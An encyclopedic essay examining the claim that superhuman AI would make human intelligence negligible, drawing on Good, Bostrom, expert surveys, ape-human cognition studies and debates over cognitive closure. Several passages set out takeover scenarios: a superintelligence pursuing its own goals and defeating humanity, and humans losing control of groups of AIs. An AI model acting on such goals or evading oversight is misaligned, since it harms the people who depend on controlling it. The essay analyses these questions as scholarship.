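# Whether superhuman AI would make human intelligence negligible

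## What the claim says, who makes it and how it could be tested

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Stricter definitions also require it to exceed large groups of human experts. Some people who expect such a system also make the negligibility claim, which is that once AI surpasses human cognition, the human intellectual contribution will become too small to matter, much as an ant's thinking does not matter to a road builder.

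The claim is that machines could get far ahead of people and that people working with those machines would barely improve the result. These two ideas need separate evidence, but writers on the subject often infer the second from the first without giving an argument.

### The main statements

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the claim its classic form in 1965, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that it would leave human intelligence "far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention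 that man need ever make".

Good's conclusion that machines would gain a growing lead over people has more support than his conclusion that people would need to invent nothing more. The lead would grow if each machine could design a better one. But the need for human invention would end only if people added nothing to the machines' own efforts. Good's definition doesn't address this, because it compares the machine with a single man, not with the same machine plus some people.

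Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, popularized the idea in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and described three forms of it. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom's example was a digital copy of a brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organized so well that together they far outperform any existing mind or institution. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than apes.

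These forms leave people in different positions. A person could in principle retrace every step of a mind that was only faster, but would always be behind it. A collective can have human members. Only the quality form raises the possibility that people could never follow the machine's thinking, however long they had. Bostrom also set two thresholds, parity with one human and parity with the combined intellect of humanity, and reserved the term "strong superintelligence" for systems far above the second. A machine could therefore outperform every individual and still add only modestly to what humanity can already do.

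The picture many people now have of the gap between human and superhuman intelligence comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In writings from 2008, Yudkowsky objected to the everyday scale of intelligence, which has the village idiot at the bottom and Einstein at the top. Yudkowsky argued that all humans share nearly the same brain design, so on a scale wide enough for every possible mind, those two would be almost at the same point, with a great deal of room above them. If that is right, AI should seem to improve slowly for years below the human range, then cross it in very little time, with no particular reason to stop just past Einstein. The scale has no units, so it conveys how large Yudkowsky expects the gap to be but gives no way to measure it.

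Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, drew the bleakest conclusion from this idea in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would pursue its own goals, and that humanity would lose the resulting contest, with human resistance making a negligible difference.

Elon Musk, whose companies build AI models and robots, has put a number on the claim. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he guessed that AI would exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years. If the trend continued, he said, human intelligence would at some point be "less than 1% of all intelligence". If he had a unit in mind, it was power consumption, since he spoke of how many petawatts of intelligence would be silicon and how many biological. He found it "difficult to imagine" that humans with 1% of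 the intelligence would be in charge. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, published in July 2026, he repeated the five-year guess, called human control unlikely in ten years' time, and likened people to chimpanzees. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, had already reported his prediction that the notion of a human economy would come to seem "very quaint in retrospect".

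### Four meanings of "negligible"

Good wrote about invention, Yudkowsky and Soares about survival, and Musk about a percentage. At least four different things could become negligible:

- the human share, meaning the fraction of all cognitive work that humans do;
- the human marginal contribution, meaning how much better humans and AI together do than the AI alone;
- people's ability to follow what machines do, whether by understanding it or at least by checking it;
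- people's power to affect outcomes.

Musk's 1% is a share, and share is a poor guide to contribution. If an archive is locked with a twelve-digit code, a machine that tries codes one by one may need up to a trillion attempts. If a person remembers the first six digits, the machine needs at most a million. Remembering them is one step against up to a million trials, but it makes the longest possible search a million times shorter. Conversely, a thousand clerks who re-add by hand what a computer has already added correctly do most of the thinking but contribute nothing.

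A defender of the negligibility claim can reply that a superintelligence would already know whatever the person knows, or would find it out sooner. That may be true, but it is a claim about how much the person would add, and no figure for the human share can establish it.

People who contribute almost nothing to a piece of work may still be able to understand it or control it. A mathematician may be able to check a machine's proof line by line without any hope of having found it, and the owners of a company can close a laboratory whose work none of them understands. So a 1% share is not enough by itself to support Musk's conclusion that humans would lose control. Musk also says that people can still try to give AI good values. If they succeed, their early choices would go on shaping outcomes long after the human share had shrunk to almost nothing.

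### A test: the system alone against the system with people

Let P(AI) be how well a system performs alone, P(H) how well people perform without it, and P(AI+H) how well the two perform together. The AI's lead is P(AI) − P(H), and the human marginal contribution is P(AI+H) − P(AI). The lead can become enormous while the contribution stays above zero. The contribution can also fall below zero, for instance when people overrule a system that was right.

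*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, states most clearly what it would take for the human contribution to vanish. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Beyond ASI is universal AI, a theoretical limit that no computer can reach, though ever stronger systems could approximate it.

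One proposed benchmark for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The benchmark specifies a date because people can do more with better tools. Without a cutoff, they could match any machine by first building it and then using it.

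Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system counts as ASI when it performs almost identically with and without a large group of humans (P(AI+H) ≈ P(AI) in the notation above). They judge this a higher bar than their own definition, possibly a much higher one, because people might keep using AI to amplify their abilities well after ASI had arrived. A machine could outperform an entire research field and still do better with people than without them.

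They decline to adopt the definition because they think humans would still be needed to direct a powerful ASI toward outputs that humans find useful and worthwhile, even if humans could add no cognitive work to it. How far this objection weakens the negligibility claim depends on what counts as a contribution. Saying what one wants may take very little thought, and a system that predicted people's wishes well would need to ask them less and less often. But if the results are meant for people, their quality depends on what people value, however good the system is at solving problems. The objection therefore supports the importance of human direction more than that of human problem-solving, and it assumes that people will still be in a position to give directions.

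The test is hard to run. Genewein and colleagues have in mind a general intelligence score, which averages performance over too many tasks for anyone to compute in full. An average can also hide differences between tasks, since people might add nothing on most of them and be indispensable on a few. A practical version of the test has to pick particular tasks, give the system the same time and tools in both conditions, and report the results for each task.

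Many similar-sounding milestones do not make this comparison. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. They describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This compares P(AI) with P(H) and leaves out the option of using both, so a company could reach that point and still have good reason to keep its human researchers.

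### The assumption of a single scale

Most versions of the claim rest on what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the linear model of intelligence, the assumption that all minds can be ranked, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. They point out that a graph of intelligence rising exponentially over time is meaningful only if intelligence can be plotted on a single axis. Yudkowsky's picture requires a stronger assumption, since it depends on the distances between minds as well as their order.

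The main dissenters object on different grounds. The psychologist Howard Gardner thinks humans are predisposed to a variety of specific intellectual operations and lack a single all-purpose ability. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who did much to popularize the term AGI, thinks it is difficult to place all possible systems in a simple hierarchy with humans at a known level. The philosopher Susan Schneider describes "savant" systems, which are far above humans at some things, far below them at others, and don't fit anywhere on the usual path from narrow AI to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there are too many possible goals and environments to combine into one number without weighting them arbitrarily.

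One version of the claim does not need a scale of intelligence. If a machine is at least as good as people at every task and better at some, a relation known as dominance, it ranks above them however one weights the tasks. Bostrom's definition comes close to this because it covers "virtually all domains". But dominance does not establish how large the machine's lead is, or whether people and the machine together would do better than the machine alone.

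### What experts expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers on these questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in 2025, reports the newest available results, from 2,778 researchers who answered in October 2023. The researchers read a definition of high-level machine intelligence, the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They were told to ignore tasks, such as sitting on a jury, where being human is itself the advantage. One question was how likely AI is to be vastly better than humans across all professions within a given time of that point. The median answer was 10% for two years and 60% for thirty years.

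Those numbers have changed little. In the 2016 round the medians were 10% and 50%. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 about machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions", and found medians of 10% and 75%. The medians were 5% and 50% among the hundred most-cited AI authors in their sample, and 15% and 90% among people at a conference on AGI. The typical respondent has therefore long thought that AI was unlikely to gain a vast lead soon after matching humans, but had at least an even chance of doing so within a generation. This stability could reflect a robust judgment, but because the technology changed so much over those years, it could equally mean that the answers owe little to evidence.

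A more recent panel considered a much lower threshold than AI vastly exceeding everyone. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute questioned AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The panel's closest forecast to the larger claim was its rating of AI's likely impact by 2040. Experts gave an average chance of 11% to the top level of impact, which has the rise of humans as its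 example.

None of these questions was about whether people would still improve on what the machines do alone. The answers are also opinions rather than measurements, and they shift with the wording. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at all tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an extreme case from an earlier study by the institute, in which switching from percentages to "1 in X" odds, with some example probabilities, changed the median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the organizers recommend treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

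The answers also depend on who is asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of surveyed staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier companies. Company staff see more of the newest systems but also have more to gain from believing in them, and a survey cannot separate these two influences.

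Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. This is a reason to give less weight to the later dates in these surveys. It is weak evidence about the size of any eventual gap between machine and human intelligence, because a forecaster can be right about when machines will reach a human benchmark and wrong about how far they will go beyond it.

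## Evidence from comparing humans with other animals

Expert surveys cannot settle how far AI might surpass humans, so people who expect an enormous gap often point to animals. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, yet they add nothing to human science and have no say in whether their forests survive. If AI surpasses human intelligence by as much as humans surpass chimpanzees, human thinking would presumably matter as little to AI as chimpanzee thinking matters to humans. Using ants instead of chimpanzees in the comparison implies a wider gap, in which human thinking would matter even less.

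The essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* says the comparison has an obvious appeal because humans are a smarter sort of ape and they decide the future of life on Earth, but it goes on to question the comparison. Yudkowsky used the comparison in a 2017 reply to François Chollet, an AI researcher who had argued against an intelligence explosion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the reply. Musk told Axios that humans far outstripped the other primates in intelligence and confined them to "a very small habitat", and that the same could happen to humans.

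For the analogy to work as an argument, at least three things have to be true:

- Chimpanzees, humans and future AI have places on a common scale, so that "as far above" has a meaning.
- The step from humans to AI resembles the step from apes to humans, so that whatever produced the human lead can also produce the machines' lead.
- Humans have not already crossed a threshold, such as the start of abstract thought, beyond which further gains in intelligence change less.

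Even then, the analogy mostly concerns the size of the lead and who holds power. A sheepdog is far less intelligent than a shepherd by any general measure, but the two together gather a flock better than the shepherd alone. A less intelligent mind can improve the joint result if it does something the more intelligent one finds harder and the two can coordinate.

### One set of tests for toddlers and apes

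If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, they should do better on every kind of task, and by similar amounts. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this prediction in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans at a care center in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school, so reading and arithmetic lessons could not explain any lead they had.

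The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks involved communication, learning by watching, and working out what another person was looking at or trying to do. The table gives the share of correct responses overall and on some individual tasks.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
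| Tracking a hidden reward as it changes places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Inferring from a noise where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution someone has demonstrated | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children did about twice as well on the social ones. The largest difference was in copying a demonstrated solution. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that children use these skills to acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge.

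The tie between children and chimpanzees on physical tasks is inexact, partly because guessing could succeed on 90% of those tasks but only a third of the social ones, which narrows the physical differences between species. The children also beat the chimpanzees on all three causal tasks that required a judgment before acting. Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that the special human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, whereas the children's brains had years of development ahead of them, so the study shows early human abilities and provides little evidence about adults. A late-developing general intelligence could explain why toddlers have no overall lead on physical tasks, but not why they already have such a large lead on social ones.

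These results count against a common scale, because the ranking of species changes with the task. Herrmann and colleagues mention an even clearer case, in which dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a machine's excellent results on one type of test likewise do not justify assumptions about its broad ability.

### Chimpanzee memory for numerals

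A well-known experiment seemed to show chimpanzees outperforming people on a purely mental task. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, primatologists at Kyoto University, flashed five numerals on a touch screen for 210 milliseconds and then covered them with white squares. Participants had to recall the numerals' positions and order. A young chimpanzee named Ayumu answered correctly about 79% of the time, and none of the nine human participants came close.

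However, Ayumu had practiced for many sessions, and the people had not practiced at all. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) trained two people on the task, and both reached Ayumu's accuracy. A year later, Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two university students substantially outperformed Ayumu after adequate practice. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins reviewed the dispute and concluded that the claim of superior chimpanzee memory does not hold up. The claim still circulates, including in writing that questions the ape analogy.

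Matsuzawa tried to explain chimpanzees' supposed superiority in Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, speculating that human ancestors gave up this kind of sharp memory in exchange for language and other higher functions. Such a trade-off would count against a common scale, because humans would not simply have more of every ability than chimpanzees. But trained people later matched Ayumu's performance, which left little superiority to explain.

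Humans do better than chimpanzees in broader comparisons of working memory, the information a mind can hold and use at one time. In *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) review experiments and estimate that chimpanzees can hold about two items and adult humans about seven, with chimpanzees performing like children of four or five. These numbers depend on the method, and by a stricter measure they also discuss, people hold only about four items. In a search task described in The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, the best chimpanzees remembered at least four of the boxes they had already chosen, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven.

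Read and colleagues argue that a larger working memory gave humans new kinds of thinking, such as recursive reasoning, in which one thought contains another of the same form. If they are right, a machine able to hold thousands of items at once might gain kinds of thinking that people lack. But people have long worked around the limit on their working memory with tools such as paper, which is much less useful to a chimpanzee. Mathematicians write fifty-page proofs and check them line by line, though no one can hold a whole proof of that length in working memory.

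### A larger primate brain

By neuron count, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, scaled up. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by turning brain tissue into a liquid suspension and counting the cell nuclei in it. Using counts from other primates, she predicted in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that a primate brain weighing 1.5 kilograms should have 93 billion neurons. Human brains of that weight have about 86 billion. A rodent brain of the same weight would have only 12 billion, because rodents' neurons get larger as their brains grow.

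The widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, pointed out that it comes from four men's brains, which only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five older women gave an average between 61 and 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the original figure and stressed the difficulty of studying human brains after death. The dispute makes little difference to the comparison with apes. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel gives predicted totals of 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas, so even the lowest human estimate is nearly twice the gorilla figure.

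But the total number of neurons cannot be the whole explanation. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human figure. All but about 6 billion were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Counts for the cerebral cortex alone fit human abilities better. *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (Neuroscience News, 2016) gives about 16 billion for humans, 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion for chimpanzees.

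Herculano-Houzel compares baboons, gorillas and humans. Gorillas have roughly three times as many neurons as baboons, and humans have roughly three times as many as gorillas. Yet gorillas live much as other apes do, while humans have built cities and spacecraft. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, or that it may jump when a brain passes some critical point. Exponential growth would favor the analogy between humans' advantage over other animals and superhuman AI's advantage over humans, since further enlargement would bring ever larger gains. If there is a critical point instead, another one may lie above the human level, or humans may have already passed the only one that matters.

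Herculano-Houzel's work on energy gives a reason to think that larger brains would have been useful. *In the Light of Evolution* estimates that neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day per billion, so a human brain needs around 516 kilocalories a day, a quarter of what the body uses. She argues that great apes could not find enough raw food to support so many neurons, and that human ancestors may have managed it only by cooking. If brains stopped growing because food was limited, we cannot infer whether more neurons would have stopped helping.

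### Three explanations of the human lead

If brain size explains the human lead, AI should keep gaining from greater scale, and a machine that exceeds the human brain by as much as the human brain exceeds an ape's should bring another leap of the same kind. This explanation supports the ape analogy more than any other does, but it does not easily explain why farming and writing came so late. Herculano-Houzel estimates from skull sizes that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*, an earlier human species, had 76 to 90 billion neurons, within the range of people today. Neither species developed farming or writing, and modern humans lived without them for most of their history.

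*How Smart Are Humans?*, an essay labeled as free speculation, instead attributes most of humans' success to their being the only species with complex symbolic language. It suggests that humans are perhaps one and a half times as intelligent as other primates. Since a species can acquire language only once, AI might be considerably smarter than people without being incomprehensible to them.

Part of the essay's case rests on children who grew up without language and seemed no better than animals at solving problems. That evidence is poor. The best-known case, a girl called Genie, spent her first thirteen years in isolation and suffered severe abuse, so nobody can say how much of the harm came from the lack of language. But the essay's main point doesn't depend on such cases. Language helps any species that has it, so human achievements make human brains look better at solving problems, compared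 with animal brains, than they are.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich emphasizes culture that accumulates over generations. His 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* describes European explorers who got lost in places where local people lived comfortably. Robert Burke and William Wills, stranded in the Australian interior in 1861, learned from the local Yandruwandha that they could eat a plant called nardoo, but not how to prepare it safely. They died of malnutrition while eating their fill. Their brains were as good as anyone's, but they lacked the knowledge of how to prepare nardoo that the Yandruwandha had inherited.

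If Henrich is right, a single AI with a better "brain" would gain much less on its own than the ape analogy suggests. Machines' abilities would depend on how much accumulated knowledge they start with, how many of them there are, and how well they pass on what they learn. Today's language models start with a great deal of knowledge because developers train them on a large part of what humans have written. Henrich's view also suggests that people who know something the machines don't could still contribute by adding it to the machines' shared knowledge.

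The tests by Herrmann and colleagues fit this account well, because toddlers' greatest advantage over apes was in learning from a demonstration. But access to culture isn't enough. In the early 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son for nine months, and she never learned to speak. Human brains must differ from ape brains in some way that lets people absorb culture. No one knows how large that difference had to be. The three explanations also overlap, since a larger brain may have made language possible, and language may have made culture accumulate faster.

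### Whether the jump could happen again

*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), by the philosopher Magnus Vinding, gives the fullest argument that superhuman AI could not make human intelligence negligible. Vinding describes language and cumulative technology as "zero-to-one" steps. Humans went from having no physics to having theories that predict the motions of planets very accurately, and later improvements can only refine those predictions. Similarly, nobody can discover evolution by natural selection a second time. Vinding also argues that these steps took place mostly between early and modern humans, through culture, so they do not show what a better brain can achieve by itself.

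Two other writers whom Vinding quotes apply the idea to understanding. The economist Robin Hanson argues that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans can reason about many possible minds, including more capable ones. The writer Ramez Naam considers a civilization that turns a whole solar system into a computer. He argues that people today can already calculate how much computing it could do and use game theory to predict conflicts inside it, while chimpanzees know nothing comparable about human politics.

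These examples are convincing about general limits but less so about details. Someone who knows a computer's maximum speed may have no idea what it is computing, and a machine's human partners would need to know such details to improve its work. Vinding's argument also has a gap. A particular step from zero to one can happen only once, but there may be other such steps, and a species would have trouble naming those it has not taken.

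The best answer to Vinding accepts that culture produced the human lead and concludes that machines should gain even more from culture. In the discussion of *How Smart Are Humans?*, one reader argues that language is a primitive way to pass on knowledge. Teaching a student to match an unusually accomplished person is notoriously difficult, but an accomplished machine could be copied with nothing lost, and two machines might even merge what they know. The reader also argues from evolution that humans took over the world about as soon as they were able to, so they probably have only a rudimentary version of whatever ability made it possible.

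This reply shows how something like the cultural jump could recur, which the analogy with apes alone does not. But copying by itself adds no knowledge, because a thousand identical copies know only what one of them knows. To learn more, the copies have to try different things, find out what works and combine the results, and the same reader concedes that merging doesn't come automatically with copying. Tests against the physical world would also take time, however quickly the machines shared what they learned.

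The essay accepts that AI systems left unchecked would end up with most of the power on Earth, even if each was no smarter than a person. But it argues that the source of their advantage matters, because people could get useful work from separate, roughly human-level systems while restricting contact between them, and could stay involved for longer. The reader replies that a group of AIs far smarter than any group of humans would be as hard to oversee as a single superintelligence. Both could be right at different times, since people might be able to follow each AI's work at first but lose track of the whole group as it grew.

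### Trading with ants and taking orders from them

People who compare humans to ants often argue that a superintelligence would not trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replied in the 2023 essay *We Don't Trade with Ants* that ants have plenty to offer. They could clean the insides of pipes, drive other insects off crops, carry glue into tiny cracks, or agree to stay out of kitchens. Feeding them would cost very little. People make no such deals because they cannot tell ants what they want. Humans and AI systems can already talk to each other, so they would not face the main obstacle to trade with ants.

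Honeyguides, small African birds, support Grace's point. They lead people to wild bees' nests, the people break the nests open, and the birds eat the wax. The birds are much less intelligent than people, but they know where the nests are and can communicate it. For ants, it's harder to separate communication from intelligence, because a shared code would not be enough for a contract if ants lack the intelligence to understand a promise. Grace's argument therefore works best in combination with Vinding's: people can make and understand agreements, and a smarter partner would not take that ability away. Grace's argument also leaves open whether people would have anything worth buying, which depends on the economics of trade.

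Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, raises a problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that would remain even if the stronger side wanted to help. He imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve their interests, and tells the story in seven short memoirs by those humans. In the first, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters, but when a disease kills the colonies they do nothing, because their instructions cover only things that ants understand. In another, humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters breed them on huge farms and release them next to the colonies. Humans who may only give information cannot explain infection to an ant. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand, and it isn't clear that the question has an answer.

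Conitzer concludes that if the gap is really that wide, no way of instructing the stronger side looks fully satisfactory, because the weaker side lacks the concepts to understand the stronger side's best options. If ants could instruct humans, they could direct them toward food and away from anteaters, but they could not ask for an antifungal drug, because they have no concept of one. This weakens the argument that people would still be needed to direct a superintelligence even when they could no longer help it think.

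The thought experiment assumes a gap like the one between ants and humans but gives no evidence that AI will create one. Conitzer also considers the possibility that AI will not get much further than people. He finds it implausible that humans are already near a peak, given how recently they appeared. He takes more seriously the idea that people could keep learning with the help of language, culture and AI, but this would require that nothing important is beyond human understanding. As evidence against that, he cites quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively after a century. Yet physicists calculate with quantum theory to great precision and engineers use it to design lasers, so the example is better evidence of a limit on intuition than of a limit on usable understanding. Philosophers have argued directly over whether some thoughts are beyond humans altogether.

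### How much one case can support

Only one lineage has gone from ape-like abilities to science, and in that lineage brains, diet, language, social learning and population size all changed. To find out which change mattered most, researchers would need other lineages in which only some of these changes happened. Neanderthals offer a partial comparison, but little evidence survives of what they could say or teach.

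The gap between humans and chimpanzees also looks like a single step partly because the species in between are extinct. If *Homo erectus*, with an estimated 62 billion neurons, were still alive, the gap might look like a series of smaller steps. The gap reflects which species happened to survive, so it is a poor unit for measuring how far AI will go.

The human brain is built on the same plan as other primates' brains, with a few times as many neurons, yet it was the start of an enormous difference in power. A modest advantage in intelligence can therefore have very large consequences. But one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. The step from baboon to gorilla had smaller consequences, which suggests that it doesn't happen every time.

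The comparison provides even less evidence about whether people would add anything to the work of a superior machine. Chimpanzees have never been able to read a human plan, object to it and suggest a change, so their absence from human science cannot show what would happen if the less intelligent side could do all three.

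## Whether there are thoughts humans could never think

Conitzer's ants could not ask for an antifungal drug because they had no concept of one. If a superintelligence had ideas equally far beyond people, people could not follow its work or suggest improvements, however long they studied it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such ideas exist. Some defend universality, the thesis that human minds can understand or compute anything that any mind can, given time and tools. Others defend cognitive closure, the thesis that a given kind of mind can never grasp some truths.

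### Carrying out any algorithm by hand

The argument for universality starts from work that Alan Turing published in 1936. At the time, "computer" was a job title, and thousands of people did calculations by rote for businesses and governments. Turing wanted to describe exactly what they could do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, each method they followed had a finite number of exact instructions, produced its result in a finite number of steps, and required no equipment except paper and pencil and no insight or ingenuity. Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and argued that it could carry out every such method.

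Turing's thesis is that machines can match human clerks. Universality needs the converse, that clerks can match machines, which is easier to establish:

1. An AI on a digital computer is a program, and a program is a finite list of exact instructions.
2. Each instruction is simple enough for a person to carry out with paper and pencil.
3. A person who starts from the same input, makes no mistakes and never runs out of time or paper will therefore reach the same output as the AI.

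Humans could in principle compute any result that a digital AI can, given the same input, including any sensor readings and random numbers the AI uses. Turing also proved that some numbers are impossible to compute, and neither the AI nor a human clerk can compute them.

This argument is sound, but it shows little about intelligence. The clerk only has to recognize symbols and follow rules. A cheap programmable calculator with unlimited memory could do the same, and so could carry out any algorithm, but that would not make it as intelligent as Einstein.

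### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, argues for a stronger thesis in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*: people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. Turing's clerk follows a method supplied by someone else, whereas Deutsch's explainer creates new explanations. If Deutsch is right, people could not only reproduce a machine's answer but also find out why it was correct, and in principle they could have discovered it themselves.

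*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes Deutsch's main argument, a reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch argues that if brains lack only speed and memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. He thinks the world would be inexplicable only if brains lacked something that no amount of speed or memory could supply, a claim he considers "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

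Deutsch applies the same reasoning to machines. He guesses that every true AI would be a person, meaning a general-purpose explainer, and would have no higher level to reach. *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, the Christian Transhumanist Association's summary of an interview with him, gives his conclusion as "no categorical difference" between people and a superintelligent AI.

The second half of the dilemma is weak because a truth can have a natural explanation that some minds can grasp and others can't. Electrons are not supernatural just because monkeys have no concept of them. Deutsch could answer that monkeys don't explain anything, and that humans have crossed the only threshold there is. But, as with Vinding's zero-to-one steps, there may be further thresholds that humans have not crossed. Deutsch says he only "tentatively" assumes there is a single jump.

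The thesis is also hard for humans to test. As one participant in the LessWrong discussion points out, nobody can give an example of a thought that no human can think. At most, people could notice a confusion that never goes away.

Differences among people also make universality harder to defend. If it is all or nothing, a child should acquire it at some point, and it should be possible to say which adults have it. If it comes in degrees, a machine could have more of it than any person. A defender can say that people differ only in speed, knowledge and interest, but this claim needs its own evidence and does not follow from anything Turing proved.

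### The case for cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn gave the standard definition of cognitive closure. A kind of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats cannot, and humans can grasp some things that monkeys cannot. Because the human brain is a biological organ with particular strengths, McGinn sees no reason to expect that it can grasp every truth. He draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which systematically elude them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a similar idea, which he called "epistemic boundedness".

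To show how closure could work, McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It might see iron rust and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of atoms, because it cannot perceive them. So it could never understand why iron rusts, even though the explanation is entirely natural.

McGinn thinks humans can never understand how the brain produces consciousness. He argues that some property of the brain must explain it, but that people who look inward find only the experience, never its link to the brain. A full theory would also have to explain what bats experience when they navigate by echoes. McGinn doubts that anyone could understand such a theory without grasping what those experiences are like, which he thinks humans cannot do.

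If McGinn is right, a machine that forms concepts differently might solve problems that humans never could, which would make it an example of Bostrom's quality superintelligence. But cognitive closure could limit machines too. An AI that learned from human writing might share human blind spots and have others of its own. If people could grasp something that the AI could not, they could still contribute. So even if closure kept people from following a machine's thinking, the machine might still do better with their help.

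History gives reason for caution about any particular example of a thought humans could never think. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that humans could never understand the true science of matter, and McGinn admits that Locke now looks wrong. Long failure to solve a problem is therefore weak evidence that humans can't solve it.

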